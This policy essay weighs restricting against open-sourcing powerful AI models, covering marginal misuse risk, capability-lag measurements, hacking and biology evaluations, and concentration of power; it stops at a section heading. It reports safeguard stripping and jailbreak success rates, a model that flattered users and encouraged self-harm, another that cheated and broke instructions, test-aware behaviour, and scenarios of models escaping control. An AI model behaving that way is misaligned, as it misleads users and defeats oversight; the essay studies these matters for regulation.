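# Restricting or Open-Sourcing Powerful AI Models: How Regulation Could Avoid Both Failures

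## The two failures and the terms needed to judge them

Training an AI model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the patterns in its training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their most capable models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Others, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta in the United States, have published weights that anyone may download. One of the main disputes in AI policy is whether the law should allow developers to publish the weights of the most powerful models. Either answer carries a serious danger, because nobody can stop the misuse of a powerful model that anyone can download, but restricting such models to a few firms gives those firms, and the governments with authority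 over them, control of something that everyone else needs.

### What the user gets and what the developer keeps

A closed model runs on the developer's servers, and users get its answers by sending requests through a chat application or an API, a connection that lets other software send them. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, but they run it on their own machines. Because all use passes through the developer's machines, the developer can maintain safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. A host can also limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access and shut the model down, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's danger. The developer loses all these powers over a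 downloaded copy.

With an open-weight model, the user gets the model itself. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and a university can study its internals or adapt it to a language that large firms neglect. The same access lets a user remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running a model can trivially switch off the filters around it, and that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards trained into any model.

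People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Strictly, an open-source model comes with the code, the information about its training data and the legal rights that others need to study, change and share it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out key components such as the training data or the full code, without which outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. These omissions hardly matter for misuse, since the weights are enough. They matter more for concentration, because a firm with only the weights can adapt today's model but still depends on the developer for the next one.

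| | Closed service | Open-weight release | Fully open-source release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | Answers, through an application or API | The weights, usually without the data or training code | The weights, the code, and the data or detailed information about it |
| What the user can do | Send requests; sometimes fine-tune on the developer's servers | Run the model privately, fine-tune it, strip its safeguards, pass on copies | All of that, plus examine how the developer made the model and try to remake it |
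| What the developer can still do | Monitor, limit, repair, suspend or withdraw the model | Offer a repaired version, ask websites to remove copies, invoke the licence | The same, with few licence terms to invoke |

### A release that nobody can reverse

Developers can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but they cannot undo the release. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in early 2019 and published them later that year.

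Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Several partial remedies exist. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. Licences only restrain people who respect them: Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese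 military purposes although the licence forbade it. Developers can also plant a hidden fingerprint in the weights so that investigators can trace an altered copy to its source, though tracing a copy does not recover it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this technique and warns that such signals are harder to sustain in open-weight models.

A regulator has reason to delay a model's publication, because publication cannot be undone and a model held back for six months can still be published afterwards. In the meantime, though, people must rent the model from whoever has it or go without. A closed model's weights could also be stolen, and the thieves could strip its safeguards just as someone who downloads an open model can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, though it cites research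 suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

### How each failure comes about

Open release leads to misuse when a developer publishes a model that can help with something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems or making a pathogen, and someone who wants that help downloads it. That person removes the safeguards and runs the model on private hardware, where nobody else sees the requests. By the time the harm is discovered, copies have spread and the developer cannot withdraw them.

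Milder versions of this have already happened. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Catastrophic misuse is still a forecast. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse had yet appeared, but warned against treating that as proof of safety. If a model contains no dangerous information that its user could not easily find elsewhere, it makes little difference how quickly someone can remove its safeguards.

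Restriction leads to concentrated power more slowly. A rule forbids publication, or requires a licence that only large firms can obtain. Everyone else rents access on terms those firms set, and builds products, research and public services on it. After some years the firms can raise prices, refuse customers or shape what the model tells people, and a government with authority over the firms can make them do so. Power is concentrated, in this sense, when a few firms or officials control a capability that others need and cannot replace. If customers can switch to a comparable model, restriction does not have this effect.

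The last step can happen quickly, as it did in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply, and that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The recall worked on the day the order arrived, which a defender of closed models can cite as a point in favor of such models, but every customer, American or foreign, lost access through a decision they had no part in.

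### Why the remedies collide

The obvious way to reduce misuse is to limit who may hold a model's weights, but this leaves more people renting access from fewer holders. Publishing the weights, the obvious remedy for that concentration, creates copies that no one can recall. This is why the problem is compared to Scylla and Charybdis, the monster and the whirlpool on either side of a strait in Greek myth, where a ship that avoided one came within reach of the other.

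Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes on risks to civilisation, described these two failures to the podcaster Joe Rogan when GPT-3 was still a leading example of AI. They pictured society as a ball rolling down a bowling alley with a gutter on each side. Center for Humane Technology's *A Deeper Dive into the Meta Crisis* calls the gutters "centralized dystopia" and "decentralized chaos and catastrophe", and adds that people may turn to central control in response to the dangers of widely distributed power. Harris later applied the scheme directly to AI in a TED talk of April 2025. In *The Narrow Path*, he called the two policies "Let It Rip" and "Lock It Down", and complained that the supporters of each prefer not to discuss where their own policy leads. His alternative is to match power with responsibility at every level, but this principle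 still needs a rule to go with it.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made the case about concentration in much more detail in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly a licence to develop them. Many of the white paper's writers had links to OpenAI and Google.

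Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a narrow service built on it. People inside the company still have the full model, which can do far more than the service, including help build its successor, so their lead grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a strong motive to steal the weights, or to get a position at the company or licensing agency that controls them. On this account, restriction could cause both failures at once, leaving the best models in the hands of a few firms and people who stole them.

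Howard then considered two futures. If AI progress levels off, strict licensing is an annoyance that protects some incumbents. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the case meant to justify licensing, the rule does the most damage because it will have placed AI in very few hands. Howard preferred to regulate how models are used. He would hold people liable for the harm they do with a model, make them disclose when they connect one to sensitive infrastructure, and harden the laboratories and machines that an attacker would need.

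Howard's argument about power is hard to dismiss, but his alternative is weaker. Liability deters people who have something to lose and whom a court can find. It does little to stop an anonymous attacker, and it cannot undo an epidemic. Howard's observation that anyone can easily copy weights also weakens his case, because it means a mistaken release is permanent. He told readers there was time, citing an estimate of under 1% for transformative general AI by 2043, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated. These objections don't answer his main point, that a licence with no check on its holders gives them power.

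Others looked for a way between the two dangers. The 2023 forum post *Against the Open Source / Closed Source Dichotomy* proposed "regulated source", in which a public body would decide who may share a model's code. Readers replied that this would centralise AI more than closed development does, or that someone would leak the code and make it open anyway. *Open Agency Model Can Solve the AI Regulation Dilemma* sought to stop models from helping with crimes without creating an oligopoly through strict approval rules. It proposed many specialised models from independent suppliers, but this would still require close surveillance of computing hardware. Continuations' *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*, written after the White House issued its order on AI safety in October 2023, argued that the danger of restriction lies mainly with the state, because a government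 would have to control ever more chips, algorithms and published code to keep powerful models closed.

### Is the choice a false one?

Many people reject the opposition between open and closed models, with good reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through applications, APIs and hosted fine-tuning, to published weights with or without code, data and licence restrictions. Models also differ in how dangerous they are. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but a single rule for all ten would make little sense.

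Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, add that both fears are legitimate and that the dispute between the camps has drawn attention away from other approaches. They want well-funded public-interest institutions that could study the most capable models from the inside without publishing the weights. The camps also disagree less than their slogans suggest. The companies that signed a July 2026 letter in favour of open weights conceded that such models carry "real and distinct risks", according to the text reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive rejects a ban on open-weight models, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*.

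The objection holds for most models. A regulator faces no dilemma over a small translation model, for example, and can let its developer publish it.

Much of the dilemma remains near the frontier, the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given time. At each of the seven levels of access up to and including hosted fine-tuning, the developer keeps the weights and can withdraw the model. Once the weights are available for download, nobody can withdraw it. Under arrangements such as access for approved researchers, the developer keeps the weights, so somebody still decides who gets access. As Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge, publishing only weaker models would avoid the safety problem but leave the consolidation of power in place.

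Even publishing the strongest models would not fully solve the problem of concentration, because users need computing power and expertise to run them. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* warns of a two-tier outcome in which adaptable models are widely available but ownership of the most powerful systems remains concentrated.

Open-weight developers also catch up with closed models, partly through their own research and partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, was under a year. Restricting one model therefore delays open access to similar capabilities for a limited time, and the value of the restriction depends on how people use that time.

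For a model near the frontier, a regulator has to answer these questions, starting with the size of each danger, since the choice of remedy depends on it:

1. How much would publishing the weights add to the risk of misuse? This is the marginal risk, the risk beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow.
2. How far would a restriction concentrate supply, and who would come to depend on the holders? Chatham House has observed that policy debates often ignore this danger.
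3. Can the developer make the weights harder to misuse before release? The measure is tamper resistance, the effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards once the weights are public.
4. Which form of release fits those findings? Besides open and closed there is staged release, which widens access in steps, and structured access, which lets approved people use or study a model under set conditions without publishing its weights.
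5. What must defenders, such as software maintainers and health agencies, have ready before an open-weight model of equal ability appears?
6. If the weights stay closed, what limits the power of those who keep them?
7. Who can enforce the rule, and what happens when a developer in another country publishes a comparable model?

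## Testing what an open release would add to the risk of misuse

Criminals broke into computer networks before anyone published an AI model and would continue to do so without further releases, so a regulator deciding on a release needs to estimate how much harm it would add. This takes four steps: naming the harm and the people who might cause it, testing the model without its safeguards, comparing it with what those people already have, and stating how uncertain the result is.

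### Marginal risk as a difference

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method that many later assessments draw on. At the time, one side of the debate would show that a model could describe a dangerous pathogen accurately, and the other would reply that anyone could read the same facts on the internet. To get past this, Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing any kind of misuse:

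1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk beyond that baseline.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

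"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its list of what a risk assessment should cover, and found six incomplete. The six may still be right, but none was enough on its own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk of misuse.

They worked through two cases and reached different conclusions. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the added risk low, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models to find flaws. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the added risk considerable. Image editors and face-swapping programs had existed for years, but users could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use it, and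 many such models ran on a laptop or phone. Their judgment about security flaws depended on a stated assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, an assumption that looked much less safe by late 2026.

Marginal risk is a subtraction between two expected harms. For one kind of attack, let n be the number of attempts in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm of a success. The subscript 1 stands for a world in which the developer publishes the weights, and 0 for a world in which it does not:

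marginal risk = (n₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (n₀ × p₀ × h₀)

The marginal risk of a release depends heavily on the harm that would occur without it, as an invented example shows. Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. After a developer publishes a model, they make 1,200 attempts a year and 3% succeed, which raises the expected harm to $36 million. The marginal risk is the difference, $16 million a year. If an equally capable open-weight model was already available, the harm would be about $36 million with or without the new release, which would add almost nothing. If defenders used the new model to push the success rate back down to 2%, the release would add $4 million a year from the extra attempts. If another developer was going to publish an equal model five months later, the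 release would add $16 million a year for only five months, or about $6.7 million.

Nobody has real values for all of these quantities. Most tests measure something close to p, for a model working alone in a simulated network. The subtraction is still useful because it shows what a test has left out, but it doesn't settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be used to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and that it misses harms nobody has thought of.

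### Who would do the harm

"Cyberattack" is too broad a category to test, since a teenager, a ransomware gang and an intelligence agency would each get different help from the same model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing the attacker before any test begins, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Fixing this description in advance prevents testers from choosing a convenient attacker after they see the scores. Zhang compares it to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial.

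An intelligence agency that could train its own model gains little from a published one. A beginner may be able to run the largest open-weight models, some of which have trillions of weights, only by renting them from a hosting company that might notice abuse. The people who gain most are probably those in between, who can run and adapt a model but could not have built it.

### Testing with the safeguards absent

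Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a refusal during a test is poor evidence of safety. Developers of open-weight models had nevertheless tended to report how often the published version refused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the different approach OpenAI took before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a model of this quality from scratch, then did what that attacker might do.

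Further training brought the model's refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. Wallace and colleagues then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it practiced on 264 challenges from security competitions. They compared its performance with that of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models from China.

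In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the rest. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. It answered some written questions better than human experts but was worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Altering the model hardly changed its hacking results. No version did better than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. For instance, the model misjudged time limits or abandoned approaches that were working.

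OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) applied these findings to two questions about release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The second was whether publication would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI concluded that the answer to both was no, and published the model.

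OpenAI was judging its own product against a threshold it had written, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the work. The tests also had known flaws that could bias the result either way. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably understated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss would add. But their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training, so a patient attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

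Public assessments by governments have not gone as far. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking but none of 10 tasks that required it to build an exploit, which is a working attack on a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI described these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, but it did not test a version with the refusals removed. That hardly matters for the exploit tasks, which the model never refused, but regulators still need to know how it would answer the biology questions without its refusals.

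### Comparing the model with what attackers already have

The added risk from an open release can be measured against the best open-weight model already available or against the best closed model. The choice depends on how well the safeguards of closed models work. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a determined person could extract from a closed service by trickery. If that is realistic, an open-weight model no better than o3 would add little to the risk of misuse.

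Later evidence suggests the opposite, at least for attackers who use simple methods. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the study and has an interest in the comparison. If the safeguards on closed models hold up this well, most attackers can't already misuse those models, and the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level would add a great deal to the risk.

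How soon that happens depends on the capability lag. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurements of the lag in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from problems that a data analyst might solve to ones that call for ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

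AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over 10 runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than another closed model released seven months before it. From both sets of tests, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

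The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at advertised prices. About 70 V4-Pro runs would therefore cost as much as one Opus run. V4-Pro got less far into the network, but its low price allows more attempts, which raises n in the subtraction even when p stays low.

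Other groups have used different methods to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to a closed model from December 2025, and in hacking to one from February 2026. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, compared models by how long their tasks would take a human security expert. It estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI.

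| Source of the estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Those released January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Lyptus, as told by The Decoder | Open models as a group | Hacking | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
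| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

These figures support a lag of roughly half a year in hacking. They are much weaker evidence that the lag is shrinking, because AISI's shorter range comes from two models, and Barry's figure for a newer and stronger model is at the top of that range.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its launch on 16 July 2026, and published their first results four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the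 leading closed models achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target, 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Releasing its weights would therefore extend what open-weight models could do, but they would still be less capable than the best closed models.

The average also doesn't show that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 10 times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate with any confidence, and on a live network the early failures might alert somebody. Still, an attacker needs only one success, so a regulator should ask for the result of the best attempt as well as the average.

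Tests by the security firm Irregular gave similar results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model the firm had seen solve any of a set of long attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026. Kimi K3 had no verified success on Irregular's hardest tests, which involve finding flaws in real targets.

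### Checking a forecast made from the lag

A measured lag allows a rough forecast that later tests can check. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Mythos Preview could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to April suggests that an open-weight model with similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. The older lag of 6 to 10 months would have given October 2026 to February 2027. AISI cautioned that its measurement did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump at all.

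In July, Kimi K3 had clearly not reached that level. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. They also cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

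Evidence from outside Anthropic and the government came in October. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser, which has some 200 million users, before those fixes reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from such fixes to the flaws behind them. The model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases using about $1,000 of computing. The fixes showed it where to look, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown flaw.

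Barry's index, however, puts GLM-5.3 in August where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier, in January or February, before the April jump. So an open-weight model gained the ability that had set Mythos Preview apart in about four months, at the early end of the forecast, but did not yet match Mythos Preview overall. Adding Barry's lag to April would place that broader match in October or November.

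Tests from November suggest that this was about right. The evaluation company Vals built two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model met 73% of the goals, compared with 81% for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. In the harder network, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 goals and the OpenAI model met 27. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, and each OpenAI attempt cost $17 to $46. The reported results don't include Mythos Preview, so they can't show exactly when an open-weight model matched it, but one that came this close to a restricted model in November had probably reached the April level.

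This is one forecast about one jump, so it could have been right by luck. The early end of the range matters most for planning because attackers can use a dangerous ability as soon as one open-weight model has it. In this case, defenders therefore had four months' warning rather than seven.

### From a model's score to a person's success

In biology a model cannot do the harm by itself, since somebody has to carry out the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps with that work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 had the internet without AI, while the other 77 also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks and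 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes are too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

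There were signs of a modest benefit below that level. In cell culture, which showed the clearest difference, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

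This trial comes closer than any benchmark to measuring p₁ and p₀ for a human attacker. It also gives a reason to discount written biology tests, because models that rival experts on those tests gave novices limited help in the lab. But the trial covers only beginners working alone, and a trained biologist who needed help with one difficult step might gain more. The trial is also becoming dated. Its participants used closed models from mid-2025, and CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal in general ability to a closed model from December 2025. Open-weight models had probably passed the trial's models by June 2026, so its result does not show that they would give novices only limited help. A regulator who wanted to rely on this kind of evidence would have to pay for a new trial.

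### How tests mislead

The most common error testers make is to get too little out of the model. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model, could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. With ten million tokens, the same model could complete half of the tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours. AISI likewise says that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to them. An attacker has time to do that tuning after release, and can use tools that did not exist when the testers finished.

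The choice of benchmark can matter even more. In July, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding bugs. That same month, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on building exploits and Mythos Preview at 57%. Both results can be true because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different tasks. On CAISI's graduate-level science questions, the two models scored 91% and 93%, and a regulator who saw only those scores would have concluded that there was no lag.

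Rankings also depend on which models are tested. In November the Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in purpose-built web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. None of the five was from Anthropic. Even the joint assessment of Kimi K3 based its overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, as it acknowledges.

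Simulated networks create the opposite error by overstating what a model could do against a real target. "The Last Ones" has no defenders watching it, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the goal that its designers built in. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in. The result is not evidence that it could get through a bank's defences.

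A model can also earn its score in ways the testers did not intend. The security firm Enclave gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 11 vulnerable targets, and the model broke into all of them for $4.65. Tsarimi (2026) reviewed every command and reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* that only six of the attacks followed the planned path. The other five used routes the designers had missed. Either kind of route would serve a criminal, but the score partly measured a different skill from the one intended. In a plainer case, Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 found both successful multistage attacks and violations of instructions, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

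Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this has become more common, which means tests could miss dangerous abilities. Open weights partly address this problem because testers can train the model to do its best at the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The last problem is the choice of baseline. If each developer compares its model only with the best open-weight model already available, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose a regulator allows each release to add up to 10% to the expected harm, and each adds the full 10%. After eight releases, the expected harm has more than doubled, even though every release complied with the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. A regulator could do so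 by measuring risk against a fixed reference point, such as the open-weight models available on a given date, and capping the total increase.

Because these errors run in different directions, a single score is a poor basis for a decision. A more useful finding would be that GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into attacks on a real browser for about $1,000, that its performance against a well-defended network is unknown, and that attackers may get more out of it than testers have. Testers would also specify what kind of attacker they had in mind. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. A regulator who demands proof of safety will therefore never approve a capable model, but if the regulator waits for proof of danger instead, that proof may come after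 the weights have been released.

### Losing control of a model

Misuse requires a person who intends harm. Some researchers also fear that a capable model could pursue aims nobody gave it and resist attempts to stop it. They disagree about whether open release makes this more likely.

Those who think so point out that thousands of people may run an open-weight model with no monitoring, and a few might set it loose deliberately. One careless operator could be enough. If they are right, restraint by most developers would achieve little once another had published an equally capable model.

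The opposing view is that the greatest danger comes from the most capable models, which the leading companies have months before an open-weight equivalent appears. As long as those companies keep control of their own models, they can use them to defend against a weaker one that has escaped. Open weights also help outsiders study how models go wrong. AISI has a team whose research depends on access to weights.

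The defence argument holds only if closed models stay well ahead and their developers keep them under control. Their lead of about half a year makes the first condition plausible for now, but the margin is not large. Companies racing one another might also cut the precautions needed to keep their models under control.

There is little direct evidence on the risk of models escaping control. Kapoor and colleagues left takeover scenarios out of their framework as speculative. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and hacking but not for self-improvement, because they judged that ability far from a dangerous level and doubted that more fine-tuning would change that. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assignment on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. Straying from a task is far short of escaping control,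 but it would matter in a more capable model that nobody was watching. The same subtraction applies to this danger, with careless operators in place of attackers, but no one has yet measured p for either term.

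## Estimating how far a restriction would concentrate supply and create dependence

A rule against publishing a model's weights leaves fewer organisations able to offer what the model does. How much this matters depends on who else can offer it, so the regulator again has to compare outcomes with and without the restriction. That means counting the suppliers who would remain, estimating the effect on prices and new firms, and finding out who could cut users off. The regulator needs a separate estimate for each capability, because there may be dozens of adequate translation models but only two or three models that can build a working attack on a browser.

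### Why the frontier has few suppliers

Developers of the most capable models pay for research and training before they make a sale, and each answer they sell afterwards costs little by comparison. A firm with twice as many customers spreads the same development cost over twice as many sales. In a 2023 paper on competition in AI, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that these economies of scale push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. They expected fierce competition among less capable models.

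A shortage of chips can also limit supply, because a firm with an excellent model may still be unable to serve everyone who wants it. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that buyers of a closed model give its provider not only money but also the knowledge they reveal to make the model useful, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Prompts and corrections show a provider where its model fails, so the provider with the most users has the most to learn from. Contracts that forbid training on this material weaken the effect.

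These pressures had not produced a monopoly by July 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an analysis in a newsletter about open models, ranked eight developers by their strongest model. Anthropic and OpenAI came first, followed by Moonshot, SpaceX's AI division, Z.ai, Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Only Moonshot and Z.ai had published that model's weights or set a date for doing so. If publication were banned, both firms could stay on the list by selling access, but every other company that runs their weights would drop out of the market, and Moonshot could not meet the demand alone.

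### Measuring concentration

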